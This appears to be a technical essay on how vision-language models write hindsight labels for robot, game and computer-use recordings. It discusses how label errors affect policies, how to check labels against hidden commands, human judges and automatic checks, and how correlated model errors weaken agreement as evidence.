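The first factor is the habit, meaning how likely the action is in this scene regardless of the instruction. The second measures how well the instruction fits the action. With hindsight labels, the second factor is the probability that the labeller writes $\ell$ after this action in this scene. For the instruction "pick up the bottle" and 30% random swaps, this probability is 0.7 if the actor took the bottle and 0.3 if the actor took the cup. In the example with 800 cups and 200 bottles, the habit favours the cup by four to one, while the label favours the bottle by only seven to three. The policy is therefore more likely to take the cup, even when the instruction is to pick up the bottle. Skewed data and inaccurate labels make each other's effects worse.

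A few extra demonstrations of the neglected tasks can help a lot. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task, then tested it on four other tasks, ten times each. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when trained on no demonstrations of the other tasks, in 8 with one demonstration of each, and in 22 with two.

They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without new data. Their method predicts one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

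$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

With $\omega=1.5$ and a separately trained model to predict the action without an instruction, π0.5's success rate on the 50 new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts in which it reverted to the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The method assumes that the policy has learned what the words mean. If a labeller had consistently swapped "cup" and "bottle", exaggerating the difference the instruction makes would push the arm further towards the wrong object.

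When Fang and colleagues randomly left out instructions while fine-tuning π0.5, so that one model could predict both kinds of action, its success on one group of new tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. A missing instruction differs from a wrong one, but in both cases the policy trains on actions that the text does not help it predict.

### Inaccurate labels that still helped

*CAST* is the clearest example of a robot becoming better at following instructions even though many labels were wrong. Its main experiments use a wheeled robot that receives instructions such as "Move along the white wall". The training data are recordings of robots driving indoors and outdoors, without any text.

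Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hindsight labels from a sample of each recording's images. It then received the sequence of the robot's turns, computed from the recorded motion, and removed labels that clearly conflicted with those turns. This reduced 320,000 labels on 65,000 trajectories to 65,000 labels on 16,000 trajectories.

Gemini then generated counterfactual instructions at points where the robot could have done something else. If the robot had driven straight down a walkway, the new instruction might be "turn right at the orange table". For each instruction, Gemini also produced a simple command such as "turn right". A small policy trained on the recorded driving turned this command into a short sequence of actions, which became an alternative ending to the recording. This added 86,000 sequences.

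Eleven judges each rated 20 hindsight labels and 20 counterfactual ones, 440 in total. A label counted as correct only if it named things that were in the scene, described the robot's motion correctly and related that motion correctly to the scene. A counterfactual label also counted as wrong if its ending would have led to a collision. About 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones were correct. Gemini recognised landmarks and described the robot's behaviour well, and most of its mistakes were in how it related the two. One label described the robot as moving along a pathway towards a building, when it had left the path to get there.

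The researchers compared a VLA trained on both kinds of label with an otherwise identical one trained only on the hindsight labels. Each model attempted each of 27 instructions five times, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. The published results for the individual instructions add up to 68 successes in 135 attempts (50%) with the counterfactual data and 23 (17%) without it. The paper's text gives a smaller improvement of 27%.

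The gain did not extend to every instruction. The robot trained with the counterfactual data succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts to move to the left or right of a pillar, while the robot trained on hindsight labels alone succeeded in all 10. On instructions other than these two, the robot trained on hindsight labels alone succeeded in 13 of 125 attempts. It tended to drive sensibly regardless of the instruction, which was sometimes enough to satisfy an instruction such as "Move between the rows of chairs".

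A second experiment used a robot arm and a dataset that already had human instructions, so the 60% figure does not apply to it. With no distracting objects on the table, the arm succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts with counterfactual data and 32 of 60 without it. With distracting objects, the results for the six tasks add up to 32 successes with counterfactual data and 19 without it, although the paper prints the first total as 35. The counterfactual data clearly helped only when the robot could not infer the task from the scene and needed the instruction.

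Mutual information helps to explain how inaccurate labels could be useful. With $\ell^a$ for the simple command behind an action, *CAST* derives the lower bound

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\ \ge\ H(\ell^a\mid o)-H(\ell^a\mid \ell,o).$$

The first term grows when the data contain different commands for the same observation. The second term shrinks when the full instruction makes clear which command it requires. If the robot turns left in every recording at a junction, both terms are zero, and the policy can't learn to choose between directions even from perfectly accurate labels. If the robot instead goes left, right and straight equally often, and the instruction identifies the direction correctly 70% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two, the bound is 0.40 bits. A policy can therefore learn more about following instructions from labels with many mistakes than from accurate labels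 in a dataset where the robot always does the same thing.

These results do not show how much label error a policy can tolerate. Both navigation policies learned from the same inaccurate hindsight labels, and the researchers did not train a version with corrected labels or vary the error rate. Accurate labels might have raised success well above 50%. The counterfactual data also differ from the hindsight data in more than accuracy, because the actions were generated to match the instruction. A single mistake made a label count as wrong, so many of the 40% of hindsight labels that failed were partly right. For example, a label that misplaces the path but correctly names the building still gives the policy a useful direction.

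The paper describes its hindsight labels as capturing the robot's intent, but the judges checked only what was visible. The experiments therefore do not measure the effect of labels that state the wrong intent.

### Shuffled labels and wordy ones

Mixing up the labels on purpose shows whether a policy depends on their meaning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, did this with labels that assess a movement instead of giving an instruction. For every step of a recording, a rule-based program writes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the robot should move. A small language model, the captioner, learns to produce these labels from the robot's state and action. The policy then learns from expert demonstrations in the usual way, with an extra penalty whenever the captioner assigns the expert's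 label a lower probability for the policy's action than for the expert's. The policy never receives a label as input.

The researchers tested variants of the labels on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a lid on a box. One variant shuffled the labels at random among the recorded steps, so they kept their wording but had no relation to the steps. Another kept the meaning but replaced the short standard phrases with long, varied descriptions. The researchers trained an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy and a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. The table gives average success over five training runs.

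| Labels | Behaviour cloning | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| Accurate and concise | 80.4% | 69.2% |
| Accurate but wordy | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Shuffled | 55.6% | 62.4% |
| Written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a VLM | 55.2% | 63.6% |

For behaviour cloning, shuffling the labels removed almost all of the benefit, so the policy had gained from what the labels meant, not just from the extra text. With wordy labels, about half of the benefit remained, but this figure is uncertain because results varied so much between runs. The differences for the diffusion policy are so small that they could be due to chance.

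o4-mini's labels were no more useful than shuffled ones. They agreed with the program's labels on the progress of the task in 51.8% of cases, on the quality of the action in 46.1% and on the recommended movement in only 18.8%. Rewriting them in the program's style did not help much, with success at 56.4% for behaviour cloning. But Yang and colleagues also found that a larger captioner raised the results with o4-mini's original labels to 61.6% and 71.2%, so part of the problem lay in the small captioner's difficulty with varied language.

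Both policies performed about as well with shuffled labels as without labels, because the expert demonstrations still showed the right actions. A wrong label can do more damage when it serves as the instruction. In Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, swapping hindsight instructions between groups of attempts lowered the success rate at closing a microwave from 94% to 0%.

### Labels for rare events in a game

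Schmid and Frosio's racing agent responded only weakly when they asked it to drive in the middle of the road or away from it. Besides choosing key presses, the agent predicted whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier, and these predictions show more directly what it had learned from the VLM's labels. Schmid and Frosio compared them with the car's true position and speed, which they read from the game with a plugin and used only for evaluation.

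The predictions about moving forward had an F1 score of 96, and those about the middle of the road scored 72 or 68, depending on the requested driving style. For barrier hits, the score was 26 when the agent had to avoid the middle and 13 when it had to stay there. In the second case, the agent recognised only 8% of the hits. Its accuracy was 91%, but an agent that never predicted a hit would have had the same accuracy.

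The VLM's mistakes are one likely cause, since the same model family found only about a third of the barrier hits in the separate test of game annotation. Schmid and Frosio also point to the six-frame interval between answers and to the agent's small images of 128 by 128 pixels, which may not show the sparks from a collision. The evaluation also counted a hit whenever the car came within a set distance of the track's edge, which differs slightly from what they had asked the VLM. They had the car's true positions but did not train a second agent on them, so the experiment does not show how much of the weakness came from wrong labels.

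They argue that an agent that responds to requests needs more data than one that only copies the driver, especially if its labels are noisy. They suggest letting a partly trained agent drive and having a VLM label the new recordings without human supervision. This would give the agent practice in situations that the human driver never got into, such as recovering after drifting off course. The extra data could average out random labelling mistakes, but if the VLM misses a kind of collision in the human's driving, it would probably also miss it in the agent's.

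## Checking labels against people and known commands

To find a VLM's repeated mistakes, a developer needs something to compare its labels with. An outside judge can watch a clip and decide whether the label fits. If the actor was following a command, the developer can hide the command from the VLM and then compare it with the label. The actor can also say what they were trying to do.

An outside judge can see that a can went into the bin, and can form a view on whether a competent person who heard the label would have acted that way. But the judge has only the video, as the labeller did, so a judge who accepts "clear the table" as the person's intent is making another guess from the same evidence. The 60% that *CAST*'s judges reported therefore measures how well the labels fit the recording. Crowdsourced labels, such as those Blank and colleagues compared with NILS's, have the same limit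 if the crowd workers wrote them from the video.

### A test with hidden commands

A command is better evidence of intent because the actor had it before acting. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) used recordings of people carrying out set tasks on websites and Android phones. Other researchers had collected the recordings to train computer-use agents, so each came with a task written beforehand. Berkovitch and colleagues withheld the task and asked two people and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to infer it from the screenshots and actions.

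They scored whether the recording fulfils the label, meaning that the actions complete the task or bring up the information it asks for, and whether the label matches the original task. In their definition, one description satisfies another if every reasonable way of carrying out the first also carries out the second. A full match requires each description to satisfy the other. "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round, so the two are only a partial match.

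| Labels written by | True of the web recording | Full match with the web task | True of the Android recording | Full match with the Android task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 80% | 100% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 58% | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 44% | 78% | 59% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current labellers. The gap between the two standards is more informative because it also appears in the human labels, all of which were true of the recordings. GPT-4's gap on the web is 42 points, mostly because of labels at the wrong level of detail, which often left out requirements in the task. Gemini was more specific, but about 20% of its web labels did not match the task even partially, while only 13% were false of the recording, so at least 7% fitted the recording but named a different goal.

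Some labels contained details that the user could not have known in advance. If the task was to read recent news about Apple stock, for example, the label might name the article that the user opened. That label describes the recording accurately, but the user found the article only by searching.

A known command is also an imperfect standard. Berkovitch and colleagues rejected 17% of the Android recordings they examined by hand because the recorded actions did not carry out the task. They also rejected about 5% of the web recordings, some because the screenshots were unusable. Rejecting failures suited their purpose, since they assumed throughout that the user had succeeded, but it means the test doesn't measure whether a labeller recognises a failed attempt.

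A test for hindsight labels should include recordings in which the operator fails to carry out a known command. For example, an operator might receive the command "put a can in the bin" in two recordings, and in one the can bounces off the rim onto the floor.

| What happened | Label | True of the clip as an outcome? | Matches the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The can went in | "Put a can in the bin" | Yes | Yes |
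| The can went in | "Take a can off the table" | Yes | Partly, because it is more general |
| The can fell on the floor | "Put a can in the bin" | No | Yes |
| The can fell on the floor | "Drop a can beside the bin" | Yes | No |

A combined score would hide the difference between the two labels for the failed attempt. Separate scores let developers choose a labeller based on whether they need to know what happened or what people intended. The judges who decide whether a label is true of the clip should not know the command, because knowing it might lead them to see a success that did not happen.

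The test also needs different commands that produce similar behaviour. Operators could receive "throw away a can", "remove the left can" and "clear the table" equally often, and the researchers could keep only clips that end after the leftmost can has gone into the bin. If the clips look alike, no labeller can match the command more than a third of the time on average. A labeller that does clearly better must be using a clue the researchers overlooked, such as a camera moved between sessions.

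Collecting several labels for each clip shows whether the labels vary when the recording leaves the goal open. If a VLM labels one of these clips ten times and writes "throw away a can" every time, its labels wrongly suggest that the clip shows which goal is correct. If the labels are split roughly equally between the three goals, they match how the researchers assigned the commands. Several human annotators can label the same clips for comparison. Researchers should not count a clip as correctly labelled just because one of the ten labels matches the command, since a labeller could then raise its score by guessing many different goals.

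Even when a label matches the command, it may not match the operator's intent, because an operator can misunderstand a command or pursue a goal of their own while following it. People who follow short commands also behave more predictably than people who choose what to do, so a good result with the first group may not hold for the second. Berkovitch and colleagues expect real users to switch between tasks, change their goals along the way and make more mistakes, all of which would make their intent harder to infer.

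### When annotators agree

If no command is available, researchers often ask several people to label or judge the same clips and report how well they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. Two judges who each accept 90% of labels at random would agree on 82% of them, because both would accept 81% and both would reject 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect by chance. If the two judges agree on 91% of labels, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

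Three of the researchers in the phone and web study separately judged model-written labels for 50 recordings from each dataset. Their average kappa for whether a recording fulfilled a label was 0.79 on the web and 0.91 on Android. For whether one description satisfied another, it was 0.77 and 0.86. Given this agreement, they had a single person judge each model's labels in the main test. This is reasonable for those two questions, which are defined and can be answered by comparing texts and screenshots, but high agreement on them does not show that people can infer a user's goal.

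In the Android results, the two people who inferred the tasks produced labels that fully matched each other in 94% of recordings, but on average their labels matched the original task in only 76%. In nearly one recording in five, they must have agreed on a label that did not match the task.

Some of these cases arose because the phone was already in the requested state. If the task was to turn on Wi-Fi and Wi-Fi was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings, and people described it as a request to see them. Both annotators made a more definite mistake about a web recording, writing that the user wanted the cheapest truck. The user had booked the truck because it had 12-inch wheels, but it was also the cheapest, and nothing in the earlier clicks showed that the wheels mattered.

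Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, and these annotators agreed because they both assumed that someone who chooses a truck for no visible reason is looking at the price. A third annotator with the same assumption would have chosen the same wrong label.

Asking annotators to write down their assumptions can expose the ones they share. Berkovitch and colleagues told the people who inferred the tasks to note any difficulties and assumptions along with the label. If two annotators both write "no filter used, so I assumed price", a reviewer knows that their agreement rests on a guess. Annotators with different experience can also help. For robot recordings, one could be someone who has operated the robot and knows what the practice sessions were about.

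Disagreement can also show that a recording was hard to interpret, and a developer who forces annotators to settle on one label would lose that information. On the web recordings, the two human labels and the original task all matched in 72% of cases, and only two of the three matched in another 24%.

### How many labels to check

Checking a whole dataset by hand would cost as much as labelling it, so developers check a sample. Suppose judges find that 132 of 220 randomly chosen labels are correct. The estimated accuracy $\hat p$ is 60%, and with $n$ for the number of labels, the usual 95% margin of error is

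$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{220}}\approx 0.065.$$

The accuracy for the whole dataset is therefore probably between 53.5% and 66.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels. The 76% for people on Android comes from only 50 recordings, which gives a margin of about 12 points if each recording counts once.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. *CAST*'s audit also covered 220 hindsight labels, and each of its 11 judges rated 20 of them, so one unusually strict judge would lower 20 verdicts. If verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the 220 labels provide about as much information as 113 independent ones, and the margin grows to 9 points. Ten labels for the same clip are not independent either, because a clip that is hard to interpret affects all of them.

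Random samples often miss rare errors. Suppose one label in 200 describes a dropped can as a success. A sample of 220 labels would contain about one such error on average, and would have a 33% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, which is 1,400 labels in a dataset of 100,000.

It is better to sample clips where errors are likely, such as those where the gripper's sensors show that it lost hold of an object. Suppose these clips make up 2% of the dataset and contain all the errors, and a quarter of their labels are wrong. A sample of 220 of them would then contain about 55 mistakes, which is enough to see what goes wrong. To estimate the error rate for the whole dataset, the developer has to multiply the 25% by the clips' 2% share, which gives 0.5%. The developer also has to check a random sample of the other clips, since they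 may contain errors too.

The people checking labels can also make mistakes. Planting labels known to be false, as the auditors of *NextMe-800* did, shows how many errors a judge misses. To test whether a judge catches wrong intents, a developer can plant false labels only in recordings with a known command, because otherwise nobody can be sure the label is false.

### What the actor can report

Play data and recordings of ordinary office work have no known command to check a label against, so the best source is the person who acted. But people are unreliable about some of the causes of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave position as a reason,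 and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly explain the choice, much as an observer would. In another experiment, participants rated a job applicant after reading her application, in which the researchers varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants then said how each detail had influenced their ratings, and other people who had not read the application guessed what those influences were. The two sets of answers were closely correlated (0.77 to 0.99). Both were accurate about ratings of her intelligence. For the other three ratings, the participants' accounts had almost no relation to the real effects, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.14. Critics who reanalysed the data dispute this result and find that participants did know something about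 their own reasoning.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention, and that an observer without this knowledge is more likely to be wrong. Someone who put the leftmost can in the bin could therefore probably say whether they meant to clear the table, but their explanation of why they started on the left may be no better than an annotator's guess, as with the stockings. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of the 1977 article mixed because it was cited very widely but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

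Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the accuracy of a report depends on how and when researchers ask for it. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and the rest is soon lost. When people have to answer a question about something they no longer remember or never attended to, they infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon argue that in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked too late, or asked questions that people could answer without consulting their memory. Nisbett and Wilson say most of the questions were asked immediately, often within seconds, but Ericsson and Simon consider the delay long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory.

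The wording of the question also affects how useful the answer is as evidence. An operator who hears "Were you clearing the table?" can say yes without remembering anything. "What were you trying to do?" suggests less of an answer, and an unprompted remark such as "two more to go" is stronger evidence still. The operator also needs to be able to say "I don't know". Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns when he would win a game but said he could not explain how the patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave an explanation that did not fit the patterns.

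### Speaking during the task or recalling it later

People who speak during the task rely less on memory, but speaking can change their behaviour. In Ericsson and Simon's account, people who simply say what they are thinking may work more slowly but should otherwise do the task in the same way. In one experiment they cite, people who thought aloud took about 50% longer to solve a set of puzzles but solved as many as people who stayed silent.

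Asking people for reasons is more intrusive, because it makes them produce thoughts they might not otherwise have had. In another experiment, participants who had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle solved it in fewer moves. A robot operator who has to justify every movement might also plan more carefully than usual, so the recording would no longer show ordinary behaviour. Highly practised actions cause the opposite problem, because people do them without attending to the steps. An experienced player may be able to say that they are heading for the forest but not why they pressed a particular key.

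In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested both methods with 24 students on four kinds of problem. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It did not significantly change accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. The lower accuracy on the addition task fits Ericsson and Simon's model, since keeping partial sums in mind leaves little capacity for speech, but the gain with gambles does not, because the model predicted no change in accuracy on that task.

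Recalling thoughts later did worse on another measure, as students' accounts showed substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks even though they gave them straight after each problem. Russo and colleagues judged these accounts partly against what students said while thinking aloud, which is itself an imperfect record. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that people reported more, and gave more insight into the steps of a decision, when they spoke while making it. These findings suggest that the descriptions SIMA 2's players wrote after free play are weaker evidence of intent than remarks made during play would have been. The studies mostly used short laboratory problems, though, so they don't show how well a player remembers an hour of Valheim.

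For *Game-TARS* (2025), an agent that plays games through the keyboard and mouse, ByteDance had annotators think aloud while they played. Its developers argue that reconstructing a player's thoughts from a finished recording is almost impossible. They asked annotators to voice their thoughts at at least three key moments per minute, and recorded their speech along with the screen and all keyboard and mouse input.

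The recordings then went through several steps:

1. A speech-recognition model transcribed the audio.
2. A language model removed noise from the transcript and made it more logically consistent.
3. A program tracked the mouse cursor on the screen to correct small delays between the recorded actions and the video frames.
4. The developers moved each thought to the later action that it seemed to explain best.

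The result is good training data for an agent that should think before it acts, but the editing makes it less reliable as evidence of intent. If a player says "maybe there's iron in here, or I'll just look around", a language model editing for consistency might keep only the search for iron. Moving the thought next to the first swing of a pickaxe could then make a passing idea look like the reason for that action. None of these steps includes checking the edited text with the player. The minimum of three thoughts per minute may also lead players to make up a purpose for periods when they had none.

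Keeping the original audio and its timing would avoid most of these problems with little extra work. Developers could then use narrated play as they use recordings with hidden commands. The labeller would get the video without sound, and judges would compare its labels with what the player said at the time. If the player didn't mention a goal, the judges could still score whether the label is true of the clip, but they should leave the intent score blank.

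## Automatic checks, abstention and dataset audits

People can check a few hundred labels, but a VLM can write hundreds of thousands, so most of the checking has to be automatic. A program can use a second model to check whether the label fits the video, or compare the label with the recorded actions. It can also have an agent follow the label as an instruction and compare its behaviour with the recording, or look for similar recordings with a different label, but all four checks miss some errors.

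| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second model judges the label | "Put a can in the bin", when the can landed on the floor | A mistake that both models make |
| Comparison with the recorded actions | "Open the drawer", when the arm pushed it shut | "Put the bottle in the bin", when the arm carried a can |
| An agent carries out the label | "Turn left at the sofa", when the recorded path turns right | A wrong label that the agent ignores because the scene suggests what to do |
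| Comparison with similar recordings | One "pick up the bottle" among many recordings of cups | The same wrong label on every similar recording |

A label that names the wrong intent can pass all four checks. For example, "Remove the left can" could pass even if the person wanted one can gone and didn't care which.

### A second model's verdict

A VLM can check a label by taking the video and the label and answering whether the video shows what the label describes. The checker can be a second model or the one that wrote the label. According to *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a VLM may invent details in a long description but answer correctly when asked a short yes-or-no question about the same details. A labeller that wrote "put the bottle in the bin" might therefore answer "no" to "Is there a bottle in the video?"

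These verdicts vary a lot in reliability. The best of the 13 models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested misjudged one robot attempt in four. Models trained specifically to detect failures did worse than every general VLM except the smallest. One of these, the detector from *I-FailSense* (2025), was trained on recordings paired with either the right instruction or a wrong one. It scored 0.50, no better than chance. But the test covered attempts that went wrong during execution, so the score does not measure how well the detector recognises a wrong instruction.

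A judge can be much more accurate on the robot it was built for. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a VLM on 52,598 records of robot episodes. The VLM reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm, at a computing cost of about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. This result does not show how accurate it would be on other robots.

Judges also err in different directions. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four VLMs classified the outcomes of 200 attempts by each of three robot policies, and none classified more than about 63% of attempts correctly for any policy. When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often reported contact and an attempted grasp, and Gemini 3.1 did so more than half the time. They also often classified successful attempts as failed grasps. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. It recognised 90%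 of the failures but only 66% of the successes.

For a filter, these two rates matter more than their average. Suppose a VLM has written 1,000 labels, 600 of them correct, and a judge with GPT-5's rates checks them. It accepts 396 of the correct labels and 40 of the wrong ones, so 91% of the remaining labels are correct, but it discards more than half of the recordings. A judge with the two rates reversed has the same balanced accuracy of 0.78, but it would accept 540 correct labels and 136 wrong ones. The dataset would be larger, but only 80% of its labels would be correct.

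This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, more than 40 of the wrong labels will pass.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Another check is to have two models label the same recording independently and keep the label if they agree. Suppose each is right with probability $p$, they err independently, and two wrong labels are the same with probability $c$. The probability that a label on which they agree is right is then

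$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2c}.$$

If each model is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong labels, $c$ is 0.1. Both models are right on 49% of the recordings and give the same wrong label on only 0.9%, so 98% of the labels they agree on are right. If the models always make the same errors, they agree on every recording, but only 70% of those labels are right.

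Real models lie in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. With $c=0.6$, the share of agreed labels that are right in the example falls from 98% to 90%. It falls further if the models also tend to be wrong about the same recordings. For example, it is 84% if the second model errs on 60% of the recordings that the first gets wrong, instead of 30%.

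Models from the same company made more similar errors in this study. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so agreement between better models may not be more informative. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

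Those questions were text only, but VLMs show the same pattern. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, had 17 VLMs from eight families answer questions about images. On one benchmark, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 on average within a family and 0.53 across families. A standard formula gives the number of independent voters that $n$ models with correlation $\rho$ are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

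Five models from one family, with a correlation of 0.67, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent voters. Using a different measure, Bugaud estimates that all 17 models are equivalent to fewer than three. A weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%, while the best model alone scored 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each family a single vote corrected the answers to about a quarter of these questions but produced wrong answers to some easier ones.

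Keeping only the labels that several models confidently agree on does not remove every mistake. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the image. The researchers selected the cases for this pattern, so they don't show how common it is. Another check is to hide the part of the image that should decide the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not base it on that part.

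Agreement between models is more useful when each model has the information needed to check the answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether an answer meant the same as a known correct answer. Their majority verdict matched the human verdict in 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. It matched in 99.1% of the conversations where all eleven agreed and 94.8% of those where they did not.

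When models label the intent behind a recording, there is no correct answer to compare their labels with. Models can agree on a guess because they share an expectation, as the two annotators did when they both assumed that a user wanted the cheapest truck. Disagreement is more useful to a developer because it identifies recordings that a person should check or that should have no intent label.

### Recorded actions

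Recorded actions can be used to check labels without relying on a model's interpretation of the images. A robot's log can show that the label "open the drawer" is wrong if the arm pushed, and a click log can show that "save the file" is wrong if the user closed the window without saving. *CAST* filtered labels this way, by comparing them with the robot's turns. In one of the real-robot datasets they tested, Holk and colleagues could detect wrong labels about as well from the robot's movement data (F1 score of 90.4) as from its cameras (90.7).

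The movements often don't show which object was handled. An arm may move exactly the same way whether it carries a can or a bottle to a bin. Comparing labels with actions is also a less independent check if developers had to infer the actions from the video, as with gameplay from the internet, because a blurred stretch could mislead both the model that inferred the actions and the one that wrote the label.

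Developers also have to choose whether to give the labeller the log of actions before it writes its labels. Doing so may reduce mistakes, but the labels will then tend to fit the log, so comparing them with the log afterwards is a weaker test.

### Carrying out the label

If a label correctly describes how to reproduce a recording, an agent that follows it from the same starting point should behave in much the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, apply this test to routes through simulated buildings. One model, the generator, writes an instruction for a route. Another, the navigator, receives only the instruction and the starting point, and tries to follow the instruction. A program then compares the navigator's route with the original, which is easier than comparing a route with a sentence.

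The researchers kept an instruction for training the navigator if the routes' similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. The generator rewrote the others in the next round. They trained the generator only on instructions that the navigator had followed perfectly. After three rounds, they had about 20 million instructions.

Their comparison of existing datasets shows why they wanted a filter. They scored navigators with SPL, a measure of success that penalises detours. A navigator trained on 14,000 human-written instructions scored 55.9%, while one trained on 4.9 million generated instructions scored 50.1%. Their own navigator, trained on the refined data and then on human instructions, reached 78% on the standard test set, compared with 70% for the previous best system and 76% for people. The new system also used a stronger generator and more varied instructions, so the filter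 accounts for only part of the gain.

A matching route is weak evidence for a label if the agent would have taken it anyway. In a corridor with one exit, almost any instruction would produce a match. The robot policies that Fang and colleagues tested often performed a scene's usual task whatever the instruction, so their behaviour would match recordings of that task even when the labels were wrong. A developer can detect this by giving the agent a different instruction from the same starting point. If its behaviour does not change, the original match is weak evidence that the label is correct.

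The check can also reject a correct label because the agent lacks the skill to carry it out, which would gradually remove difficult tasks from the dataset. The labeller and the agent also learn from each other's output here, as they would if a developer trained models on the results of *BAGEL*'s loop. Both could then adopt the same non-standard meaning for a word, and the check would miss the resulting errors. Wang and colleagues make this less likely by continuing to train on human instructions. On a real robot, every check also requires an attempt and time to reset the scene.

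### "Nothing" and "unsure"

The checks so far come after a VLM has written a label. Xu and colleagues also let the VLM decline to write one, in a method called Learning from Hindsight. It relabels a robot's failed attempts while the robot is still training by reinforcement learning. The robot attempts each command several times (eight in most of the simulations) and receives a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

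$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\delta}.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

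When a group's average reward is below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt at random and asks Qwen3-VL what the robot did. The VLM receives the video, the original command and a list of the objects in the scene. Before naming a task, the VLM must check whether the gripper's fingers visibly closed around or pressed against an object, whether the object moved in response, and whether its shadow changed. If it finds none of these signs of contact, it must answer "Nothing", and the method discards the attempt. Otherwise, the VLM writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words. For example, a failed attempt to put a green container in a bowl might get the label "put the tape in the bowl".

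In a second query, the same VLM judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction. The prompt includes an instruction to compare the first and last frames and a warning that "narrating a plausible sequence of events is not evidence of completion". A "yes" gives a reward of 1, a "no" gives 0 and "unsure" gives 0.5. The training algorithm then uses these rewards together with those for the original command.

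Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer reduced the benefit on a set of simulated tasks. Without the list, the labels named objects less consistently. Without "Nothing", attempts in which the robot was idle or touched nothing became false examples of success. Without "unsure", unclear attempts received definite rewards that could be wrong.

However, an unclear attempt given a reward of 0.5 can still affect training. If a group has one success, one "unsure" and six failures, the average reward is 0.19. The unclear attempt is above average, so training makes it more likely, though less strongly than the clear success. In a group with mostly successes, training would make it less likely. Removing unclear attempts from the group would avoid both effects but leave less data.

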